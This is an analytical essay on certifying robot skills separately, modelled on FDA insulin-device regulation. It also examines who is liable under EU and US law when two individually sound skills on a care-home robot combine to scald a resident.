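The best evidence for certifying parts separately comes from US regulation of automated insulin systems for diabetes. Each system has a sensor that measures glucose under the skin, software that calculates a dose, and a pump that delivers it. A large overdose can kill the patient. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) initially approved each system as a whole, beginning with Medtronic's MiniMed 670G in 2016. In 2018 and 2019, it created a separate class for each part.

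| Class | First device | What its maker has to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Integrated continuous glucose monitor | Dexcom G6, 2018 | Accurate readings that reach other devices reliably |
| Alternate controller enabled pump | Tandem t:slim X2, 2019 | Accurate delivery, and safe operation with outside software |
| Interoperable automated glycemic controller | Tandem Control-IQ, 2019 | Suitable doses, and clear requirements for compatible sensors and pumps |

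Older glucose monitors were in the FDA's strictest category, according to T1D Exchange, a diabetes research organization. The FDA put the new classes in the middle category, where devices must meet "special controls", which are binding requirements for one type of device. A maker can sell a later device if it shows that the device meets these controls and is substantially equivalent to one already cleared.

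The sensor controls are the most exact, and the FDA made them binding for the whole class in FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022). Sensor makers compare their readings with laboratory measurements of blood taken at the same time. The requirements include:

- When the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL, more than 85% of readings are within 15 mg/dL of the laboratory value.
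- Between 70 and 180 mg/dL, more than 70% are within 15% of it, and more than 99% are within 40%.
- Across the whole range, more than 87% are within 20%.
- No reading is below 70 when the true value is above 180, or above 180 when the true value is below 70.

For the percentages, the 95% lower confidence bound has to exceed the threshold, so a high percentage in a small study isn't enough. By the calculation used for the tray skill, showing that more than 99% of readings are within 40% takes at least 299 independent readings, all within that range. The last rule covers the errors most likely to cause a dangerous dose.

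Pump makers have to show that their pumps deliver insulin accurately at different temperatures and pressures and detect blockages promptly. The pump must check the identity of any device that connects to it, share its battery level, insulin level and errors with the dosing software, and stay safe if it receives a command outside the permitted range. Its maker also needs a procedure for giving other companies the interface specification and checking that they have implemented it correctly. The pump logs every delivery, command, alarm and lost connection so the companies can work out afterwards which device was at fault.

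The maker of the dosing software must specify which sensors and pumps are good enough and how it will make sure connected devices meet that specification. It also needs clinical data and a written plan that divides responsibility for complaints, injury reports and investigations among the companies. The FDA can require the maker to keep collecting data after release to look for rare harms.

Both the pump and the software must keep the patient safe when the connection drops. Omnipod 5 does this by delivering no more than a preprogrammed background dose after 20 minutes without sensor data, according to Innolitics, which publishes summaries of FDA clearances.

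Separate classes reduce the number of full reviews. With four sensors, four pumps and four dosing programs, 12 clearances could allow 64 systems. The FDA still uses this route, and in February 2026 it cleared a software-only Medtronic algorithm for compatible pumps (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026).

Patients can't combine the devices freely, though, because the companies still have to connect and check each combination. Tidepool, a nonprofit, received clearance for its dosing software in January 2023, but the first pump to offer it didn't go on sale until 2025. Companies also still have to test the whole system, because clinical data for dosing software must come from people who are also using a sensor and a pump. Separate certification lets companies reuse those results with other devices that meet the same specification.

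When the FDA authorized Control-IQ, it also warned that lost communication or a cyberattack could still lead to a wrong dose, according to Health Data Management's *FDA clears interoperable automated glycemic controller*. A different interaction caused injuries in 2024, when a version of Tandem's phone app kept crashing and restarting, and the extra Bluetooth traffic drained the pump's battery until it shut down. The FDA reported 224 injuries. The app and the pump came from the same company, so buying everything from one maker does not rule out such faults. The case supports Leveson's argument because the fault spread through a shared battery while the dose calculation worked as intended.

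### Parts for unknown cars and shared aircraft computers

Car makers have a similar arrangement for parts. Under ISO 26262, the industry's main standard for the safety of electronics, a supplier can develop a "safety element out of context", meaning a part designed before the supplier knows which car it will go in. The supplier of a chip for brake control might assume that another circuit will restart the chip within 10 milliseconds if it stops responding. The car maker then has to check that the assumption holds in its car. If it doesn't, somebody has to change the chip or the car, or show that the difference is harmless.

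This is a contract with a named company responsible for checking the assumptions. A robot skill could come with the same kind of document, but the buyer would need an engineer to check it, and care homes rarely employ one.

Aircraft designers use integrated modular avionics, in which several functions share a computer. The guidance document DO-297 lets regulators accept the computer, each program and the combined system in stages. The operating system gives each program its own memory and fixed time slots, such as 10 milliseconds out of every 50. A faulty program then can't delay the others, and much of the evidence for a program remains valid when another program changes. The regulator still certifies the complete aircraft, and acceptance of a module only saves the aircraft maker from repeating work.

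A robot maker could use the same separation to prevent a vision model from delaying a stop command. But separate time slots don't help when two skills move the same arm or shift the robot's weight.

### Which skills could have their own certificate

The conditions that made separate certification work for insulin devices are only partly present on a general-purpose robot.

| Condition | Insulin devices | General-purpose robot |
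| --- | --- | --- |
| Few connections between parts | Mainly glucose readings, dose commands and status messages | Skills share a body, cameras, a planner, objects and floor space |
| A measurable quantity | Glucose and insulin | Speed, tilt and distance, but not what the user meant |
| A known list of hazards | Mostly too much or too little insulin | Grows with each new object, task and building |
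| A safe way to continue after a fault | A preprogrammed background dose, at least for a while | A walking robot has to keep balancing |

Of a robot's parts, a person detector is the most like a glucose sensor. A regulator could require it to miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 people within 3 metres and to report each person's distance to within 10 cm. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 3,000 independent encounters without a miss. Testing separately for people with walking frames, people in wheelchairs, children and people lying on the floor would take about 12,000 encounters. This is a lot of work, but a company could do it once and sell the detector to many robot makers.

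Each recorded gesture could also have its own certificate stating the clear space it needs. Before performing the gesture, the robot would have to confirm that its hands are empty and the space is clear.

The tray skill is harder to certify, but certification seems possible for a wheeled robot carrying cold drinks at low speed. Tilt, load, floor slope and braking are measurable, and the main hazards are spills, dropped objects and collisions. On a humanoid, the tray also affects balance, so the certificate would have to specify the robot model and its balance software. Carrying hot tea would require stricter limits and more trials.

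A fetching skill could be certified on its own if it handles only 20 listed objects and refuses everything else. A skill that fetches anything a resident names is less suited to this because it has no complete list of hazards, and a skill made of written instructions for the planner is even less suited. For both kinds, an assessor would have to test the assembled robot and repeat the test when the planner or the set of skills changes.

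Even the easier skills need at least one thorough test on a complete robot, just as dosing software needed one with its first sensor and pump. The platform maker could run that test with one person detector and one tray skill, then use the results to write specifications for replacements. A care home could then install another certified detector without repeating the whole test, but somebody would still have to drive the robot through the home's corridors to check that the lighting, slopes and floor space are within the specification.

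## Who is liable when an assembled robot causes harm

Suppose the care home's robot is carrying a full cup of tea down a corridor at 1 m/s when a resident steps out of a doorway. The give-way skill stops the robot in time by braking at 2.5 m/s², but the tray skill's contract allows only 1 m/s². The tea flies forward and scalds the resident's arm. Both skills met their specifications. The care home chose to install them together, and nobody compared the two braking figures.

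Liability determines who has to pay the resident. It is separate from a company's duties before a sale, such as assessing the machine's risks, which authorities can enforce even if nobody gets hurt. It is also separate from moral blame, since a company can owe the resident money even if it wasn't careless. A nurse who noticed the robot hurrying with hot tea last week and told nobody may deserve some blame without personally owing anything.

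### A new European law from 9 December 2026

The main European law for this case is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A correction moved that date one day earlier, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), an overview by the law firm Reed Smith. Products placed on the market before then stay under the old rules, so a robot sold in November 2026 and a skill sold for it in January 2027 could fall under different laws.

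A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries were slow to write them. By late summer 2026, Reed Smith counted only three countries that had finished.

| Progress by late summer 2026 | Countries |
| --- | --- |
| Law passed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
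| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands expected to pass their drafts in the autumn. If a country misses the deadline, a resident there generally can't rely directly on the directive against a private company. The national court still has to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, which is easier for a vague word such as "defective" than for a new rule about evidence.

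The resident must prove that they were injured, that a product was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. They don't have to prove carelessness, and it doesn't matter who bought the robot. The care home can't use the directive to recover its own losses, because only individuals can claim, and they can't claim for property used solely for work.

### Sound skills on a defective robot

Under the European Union's directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so meeting a specification is not a defence. A court must also consider the needs of the intended users, any ability of the product to acquire new features after sale, and the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it.

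| Product | Argument that it was defective | Argument that it was not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tray skill | Its developer could expect it to share a robot with a skill that brakes hard | It worked within its stated braking limit |
| Give-way skill | Its developer could expect the robot to carry hot drinks | Its purpose is to prevent collisions, and it prevented one |
| Robot | Its maker designed it to run several skills and could have capped its speed at about 0.6 m/s while it carried tea | The maker didn't choose this pair of skills |

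The strongest case is against the robot's manufacturer, at least if the robot's software had both braking figures. The directive's introduction says that a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behavior. That passage is mainly about products that learn, but it applies fairly well to a robot that gains abilities from a store. Stating a braking limit gives the tray developer only limited protection, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

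A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would fail here, because anyone could have found the conflict by comparing the two braking figures. It might succeed for a learned policy that fails once in a million trips for no apparent reason, but the test is the most advanced knowledge available, not what the company knew. Countries may remove the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products.

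### What the platform maker has consented to

Suppose instead that the tray skill itself had been defective. The platform maker would also be liable for it if somebody had added it within the "manufacturer's control". The European Union defines control to include authorizing or consenting to another company's component. A manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making installation technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid a component.

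The directive's introduction gives the example of a smart television whose maker presents it as including a video app, although the owner must download it from another company's website. The television maker is liable for defects in the app, alongside the app's developer.

| How the care home got the tray skill | Is it within the platform maker's control? |
| --- | --- |
| From the platform maker's own store, after a review | Almost certainly |
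| From another company's store that the maker presents as part of the robot | Probably |
| From a store that uses the robot's public programming interface without the maker's approval | Probably not |
| An employee copied it onto the robot against the maker's instructions | No |

Under this rule, a maker that reviews skills takes on liability that it might avoid by ignoring them. Ignoring them offers only limited protection, though, because the maker remains liable for defects in the robot itself. For example, a robot that doesn't limit how hard skills can brake while it carries hot tea may be defective even if its maker never consented to any of them.

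The platform maker normally can't avoid liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale if software within its control caused the defect. Under the directive, the maker keeps control of the robot for as long as it can send updates.

The developer of a defective skill is also liable. If the platform maker consented to the skill, the resident can claim from either company. If it didn't, the resident can still claim from the developer, provided the skill counts as a product in its own right. A developer can defend itself by proving that the fault lies in the robot's design. Both developers in the scalding case could use that defence, and it looks strong.

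### Written skills, free skills and stores

Software is a product under the directive whether it runs on the robot or on a remote server, but information is not. The European Union's examples of information include e-books, media files and "the mere source code of software". A skill that consists of a page of instructions for the planner is hard to classify because people can read it like an e-book, but the robot also acts on it. A court would probably treat the page as software because of what it does, but a developer could credibly argue that it is information.

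The directive treats files that control 3D printers and machine tools as products, which suggests that a recorded dance, as a file that moves a robot's arms, should also count as a product.

A language model on another company's server can be a component of the robot if the robot needs it for one of its functions and the platform maker has consented to it. An internet connection can't be a component, but a robot that becomes dangerous when its connection drops may be defective.

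The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a hobbyist had published the tray skill this way and the care home had downloaded it, the resident would have no product claim against the hobbyist. The platform maker would be liable for the skill's defects, however, if it had built the same skill into the robot. Giving software away doesn't by itself exempt it. A company that gives away a tray skill to sell more trays is acting commercially, and a developer who takes users' personal data in exchange usually is too.

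A store run by the platform maker offers no separate protection, because the maker is already liable as a manufacturer. An independent store can avoid most liability under the directive. If it only connects buyers and sellers, it is liable only if two conditions hold:

- It presents the skill in a way that would lead an average consumer to think the store, or somebody under its control, provides it.
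- It fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

A store that keeps good records can therefore protect itself. The greater risk is that a court decides the store imported the skill, because an importer is liable alongside a manufacturer based outside the EU. It isn't obvious who the importer is when a care home in Spain downloads a skill from a developer in Shenzhen. The special rule for platforms covers only those where consumers can buy from traders, so it may not apply to a store that sells only to businesses.

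### Who ends up paying

The directive doesn't make the care home liable for choosing a bad combination, unless installing the skills was a substantial modification that made the care home the robot's manufacturer. Otherwise, its liability depends on national negligence and contract law. But the care home's carelessness wouldn't reduce what the platform maker owes the resident, since only the resident's own fault can do that.

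Suppose the burn costs the resident €60,000 and a court finds both the robot and the tray skill defective. The resident can collect the full €60,000 from the platform maker, which then has to recover a share from the tray developer. This protects the resident if the developer has no money.

The European Union added an exception for small software firms, broadly those with fewer than 50 employees. A platform maker can agree by contract not to seek reimbursement from such a firm, and the directive makes the agreement binding. The agreement does not affect the resident's claim. A store that wants many small developers could offer these terms to all of them, but it doesn't have to, and a powerful platform maker might well demand that developers reimburse it for everything.

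If every liable company is bankrupt, the resident may get nothing. Countries can set up funds for such cases but don't have to.

### What a log can prove

A resident who sees a robot spill hot tea can't tell which program caused the spill. An investigator can often identify the program from the robot's records if they include the load, the speed, the distance to the nearest person, each skill's commands and what the base software did with those commands.

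| What the log shows | Most likely cause |
| --- | --- |
| The person appeared 0.3 m ahead, and the give-way skill commanded 2.5 m/s² | The conflict between the two skills, which the robot's design allowed |
| The person was in the camera's view for two seconds before the robot reacted | The person detector |
| The robot braked at 0.8 m/s² and the tray tilted by 9 degrees | The tray skill |
| An administrator had switched off a 0.6 m/s speed limit the day before | The care home |

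The care home and the companies hold these records, but under the product liability directive, a court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence if the resident presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can also require the disclosed evidence to be in a form that is easy to understand. If the defendant refuses to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

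Under the European Union's rules, a court also presumes a defect if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, such as a legal requirement that the robot keep a log. It does the same if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use, as when a glass bottle explodes. The resident's lawyer would compare the flying tea to the bottle, and the maker's lawyer would answer that the robot braked exactly as it should.

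The most useful presumption for this case applies when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. The resident then only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the injury, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The defendant can still rebut the presumption, most obviously with a good log. This gives an honest platform maker a reason to keep detailed records even where no law requires them.

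A log is weaker evidence if the company it might incriminate can edit it. The robot could send a digital fingerprint of each day's log to an outside party, so that later changes could be detected. Recording distances and commands instead of video would protect residents' privacy, but it would make it harder for investigators to check whether the camera missed somebody.

### The same scald in an American court

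In the United States, liability is mainly a matter of state law. The resident could sue for negligence, which requires carelessness, or under strict product liability, which requires a defective product but no carelessness.

Negligence is the natural claim against the care home. Hubbard (2014), in *Sophisticated Robots*, expects that anyone who controls an advanced general-purpose robot will need reasonable knowledge of its characteristics and will have to use reasonable care. Reasonable care might include noticing when the robot has misunderstood an order, but probably not comparing braking figures in two manifests. A jury might expect that comparison from a hospital chain with its own engineers, but not from a 30-bed home.

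As a rough test from a 1947 ruling by Judge Learned Hand, leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of injury without it, and L is the size of the loss. *Open Robotics* (Calo, 2011) cites the formula as an early recognition that liability encourages safety.

The 0.63 m/s speed cap that would have avoided the conflict adds 18 seconds per trip, or 73 hours a year at 40 trips a day. If an hour of the robot's time is worth $5, the burden B is $365 a year. If the robot would otherwise scald somebody once in 20 years, at a cost of $50,000, the expected harm PL is 0.05 × $50,000 = $2,500 a year. Leaving out the cap would be negligent by this test. Courts rarely have such exact numbers, but the gap here is large enough that precision matters little. The case is stronger against the platform maker than against the care home, because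 the maker could have added the cap for every customer at once.

The resident could also argue that the robot had a defective design. Hubbard explains that the manufacturer of a partly automated car is liable if a reasonable alternative design could have prevented the injury, even if the car is safer overall than one without the automated system. A robot that rejects incompatible skills, or slows down when it has them, is a plausible alternative design.

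The developers have a stronger defence in the United States than in Europe. Under the component-parts doctrine, as Calo describes it, the maker of a sound part isn't strictly liable when another company builds it into a defective product. The exception is usually when the part maker took a substantial role in the integration. This creates a poor incentive, because the tray developer would be safer selling its skill as it is than helping the care home set it up.

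The doctrine fits skill stores badly because it assumes that somebody built and sold the finished product. Here the care home assembled the robot, and since it doesn't sell robots, strict product liability doesn't normally apply to it. If a court also decided that the platform maker had sold a robot that wasn't defective, no seller would be strictly liable for the combination, and the resident would have to prove negligence.

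### Whether the store counts as a seller

American courts disagree about whether online marketplaces are strictly liable for defective products that other companies offer on their sites. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court ruled that Amazon could be strictly liable for another company's laptop battery, which had exploded. Amazon had taken the payment, stored the battery and shipped it in Amazon packaging. In 2021 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that Amazon could not be strictly liable under Texas law after a toddler swallowed a battery from a remote control, because Amazon had never owned the product.

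A skill store looks less like a seller than Amazon does because it has no warehouse, but it takes the payment, delivers the skill straight to the robot and can often disable the skill later. A court that followed *Bolger* could easily find that this is enough control to hold the store liable, while one that followed the Texas decision would probably ask who owned the rights to the skill.

Lawmakers are also divided. In 2025, US senators introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defects under federal law, and the RISE Act, which would shield AI developers from some suits if they publish enough about their systems. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The platform maker could still argue there that the robot was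 sound, but not that the planner acted on its own.

### Calo's argument for immunity

Ryan Calo, a law scholar then at Stanford, proposed a very different rule before robot skill stores existed. *Open Robotics* calls a robot "open" if it has no fixed purpose, accepts software from other companies and lets owners change its parts. The argument has five steps:

1. Open robots will improve faster than closed ones, as personal computers did.
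2. Courts could protect computer makers from most suits because a crashed program rarely injures anybody, but robots can injure people directly.
3. The maker of an open robot can face suits over uses it didn't choose, and the usual defences work poorly for it.
4. Makers and investors will therefore prefer closed robots.
5. A limited immunity would prevent this without excusing bad design.

The claim about innovation is plausible, and the variety of apps for Reachy Mini is modest evidence for it. The contrast with computers is also sound. Under the economic loss doctrine, courts have mostly confined disputes over faulty software to the sales contract, so a user who loses a term paper doesn't win damages from Microsoft. The doctrine doesn't apply to bodily injuries such as burns.

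Calo gives several reasons why the usual defences fail. A maker can't easily claim that a customer misused a robot with no set purpose, or that a modification was improper when the robot was built to be modified. A court may also struggle to work out whether the hardware, the operating system or an app caused an accident. The last reason is weaker than it was in 2011, because a robot can now record every skill's commands. The component-parts doctrine and the defence that a later alteration caused the defect also give makers some protection.

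The prediction that makers will retreat to closed robots is the least certain step in Calo's argument. Unitree, OpenMind and LimX have opened stores without any such immunity. In 2014, Hubbard saw no reluctance among carmakers to introduce automated features, and concluded that existing law balances safety and innovation well. But Calo expected the retreat to follow one or more prominent lawsuits, and there seems to have been no such lawsuit over an installed robot skill, so his prediction remains untested.

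### What the immunity would cover

Calo (2009), in *Robotics & The Law*, had already objected to reports that the proposal was for total immunity. The 2011 version would block suits against the maker of an open robot over how a customer used it, what outside software the customer ran, or how the customer changed the hardware. For example, if a robot running another company's gardening software broke a neighbor's fence, the neighbor couldn't sue the robot's maker. Skill developers would get no immunity, because they know better than the robot's maker what their software is for. Congress could end the immunity once the industry matured.

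The precedents for robot immunity are narrower than they look. Calo points to a 1996 law, Section 230, that protects websites from most suits over what users post, and a 2005 law that protects gun makers when somebody misuses a gun criminally or unlawfully. Robot immunity, unlike the gun law, would cover ordinary uses such as carrying tea.

The proposal is also unclear about the scalding case. In one place, it lets a victim recover if negligent platform design caused the damage "entirely". In another, the victim only has to show that the problem was clearly related to the design. The resident would lose under the first wording, because the choice of skills contributed to the scald, but might recover under the second, because the design included no check for conflicts.

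The strongest objection to limited immunity is that it removes a reason to make combinations of skills safe. Calo rejects blanket immunity because it would do the same for robots in general. The platform maker is best placed to compare braking figures, but it would no longer be liable for failing to do so. Economists and lawyers dispute how much liability improves safety. Polinsky and Shavell, whom Calo cites, doubt that liability adds much safety for widely sold products, since sellers already fear regulators and bad publicity. Their argument is more convincing for a famous brand of car than for a new skill whose faults are not publicly known.

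The other objection is that if the maker is immune, the resident may go uncompensated, for example when the tray developer is two people with no savings. Calo accepts this and warns that the sight of uncompensated victims could harm the industry as much as lawsuits would. The resident also never agreed to take the risk, unlike a hobbyist who modifies a robot at home.

### Later replies

Calo kept defending the idea, and a later post published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society called for "a narrow immunity" like those for aviation, firearms and the internet. Technology Liberation Front's *A Section 230 for the “Makers” Movement* (2016) argued for extending this kind of protection to other technologies and industries.

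Economists have proposed almost the reverse. *Liability for robots II* (2022) presents a formal model of "manufacturer residual liability", in which the manufacturer pays if the operator and the victim both took due care. In the corridor example, the resident did nothing wrong by stepping out of a doorway, so the manufacturer would pay if the care home had followed its instructions. The care home would pay if it had switched off a speed limit.

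This rule suits the scalding case well because it gives the manufacturer a reason to remove dangers that nobody else can. But it is harder to apply to a robot with three manufacturers, one for the body and two for the skills, because a court would still need a rule for dividing the damages among them.

Hubbard raises a practical problem for any rule that shifts costs from operators to manufacturers. Product cases need expert witnesses, so lawyers take them only when the damages are high. A resident with a minor burn might win a simple negligence claim against the care home but never find a lawyer for a case about braking software. Insurance that pays regardless of fault could help, but it would cover more accidents and might cost more.

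### Cooper's restrictive licence

At a 2013 conference, Diana Marina Cooper, a law student in Ottawa, proposed dealing with the same problem by contract. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) describes Cooper's draft Ethical Robot License, which anyone who used an open robot design would have to accept. The license would ban weapons, robots that defend themselves, and some police and military uses. It would also require users to register their changes in a central database and collect personal data only from people who opted in.

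Cooper's *The Traps of Open Source for Sensor Journalism* explains how licence restrictions would help a developer. Suppose a journalist modifies a drone's open-source collision-avoidance radar so that it also tracks the weather, and the drone hits somebody. An ordinary open licence allows the change, so the radar's original developer can't object to it. If the licence had forbidden users to remove safety features, the developer could argue that the journalist misused the design.

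Brad Templeton objected at the conference that open-source communities value the freedom to modify and use technology as they like. Cooper agreed that a licence can't stop people from breaking it. The idea has spread anyway. *Can Open Source Licenses Help Regulate Lethal Autonomous Weapons?* describes a larger movement of "ethics-driven licenses", which are popular open-source licences with added bans on uses such as human rights violations.

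Cooper's licence would do little in the scald case, because nobody removed a safety feature or built a weapon. A useful licence would need a term such as "do not carry hot liquids above 0.6 m/s with a skill that brakes harder than 1 m/s²", and a developer who could write that term could more easily program the limit. Even with that term, the misuse defence might fail, because manufacturers have to expect some carelessness from users.

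### Terms that the resident never accepted

Store terms usually place the risk on the developer or the user. Apple's developer agreement, for example, requires the terms of every iPhone app to state that the developer, not Apple, is responsible for product liability claims from users or anyone else. Open-source licences limit the developer's liability too. Hugging Face publishes Reachy Mini's software under the Apache License, which offers it "as is" and excludes contributors' liability for damage as far as the law allows. A care home that installed a skill under such a licence might have no contract claim against the skill's developer.

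These terms don't bind the scalded resident, who never agreed to them. Even if the resident had signed a contract, a company couldn't use it to exclude or limit its liability under the European Union's directive. A line in the care home's admission papers accepting "all risks from robots" would therefore not protect the platform maker from that liability. In the United States, a waiver that the resident signed might have some effect, depending on the state and the wording.

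The terms still matter because they can decide which company pays in the end. The tray developer may have promised to reimburse the platform maker for all claims, in a clause that few buyers or developers will read before the first accident. If so, the developer must cover a €60,000 judgment against the maker. A developer who sells a skill for €20 would need 3,000 sales to raise that amount.

### Insurance for a robot that changes

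Insurance can make sure that someone is able to pay for the harm. Calo suggests that owners could buy it, or that the law could require it, at a price that depends on how mobile, strong and autonomous the robot is. The price would also depend on what the robot is used for and whether children or strangers are present. In the speed-cap example, the expected loss without the cap is $2,500 a year, so an insurer would charge at least that. An insurer that learned of the cap could offer a large discount.

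Calo admits that an open robot is difficult to insure because it changes. A care home could insure a robot that greets visitors, then install a tea-carrying skill the next day. The policy could list the skills and versions it covers, and the robot could report any change to the insurer. This would be inconvenient, but it would give the care home an outside expert with money at stake in each new combination.

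Care homes usually have general liability insurance, but a policy that would cover a scald caused by a nurse may not cover one caused by a robot. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. An insurer that adopted one might refuse to pay if a language model had planned the delivery. Reed Smith advises companies to check their policies for exclusions before the European rules take effect.

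### What each rule would lead people to do

| Rule | Platform maker | Skill developer | Care home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European directive | Checks combinations and keeps logs, or allows fewer skills | States its limits and asks for a reimbursement waiver | Feels little direct pressure, except from national negligence law |
| Current US law | Adds cheap safeguards that a jury would call reasonable | Sells a sound part and avoids helping with integration | Learns the robot's limits and trains its staff |
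| Calo's immunity | Opens the robot to more skills, with less reason to check them together | Buys insurance or leaves the market | Buys insurance and chooses skills more carefully |
| Cooper's licence | Writes restrictions into its licence | Keeps safety features and registers changes | Avoids forbidden uses, if it reads the licence |
| Residual liability | Removes dangers that careful users can't avoid | Depends on how courts divide the bill | Keeps evidence that it followed instructions |

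The easiest way to prevent the scald was to compare two numbers when the care home pressed "Install". The platform maker could build that comparison into every robot, while each care home would have to learn how to do it. This is a reason to make the platform maker pay first, as the European directive probably would.

Calo's worry still applies to a small maker that one large judgment would bankrupt. Lawmakers could address it by granting immunity only to makers that check skills for known conflicts, keep logs that outsiders can trust, and carry enough insurance to pay victims. The maker of the care home's robot wouldn't qualify, because its software never compared the braking figures.
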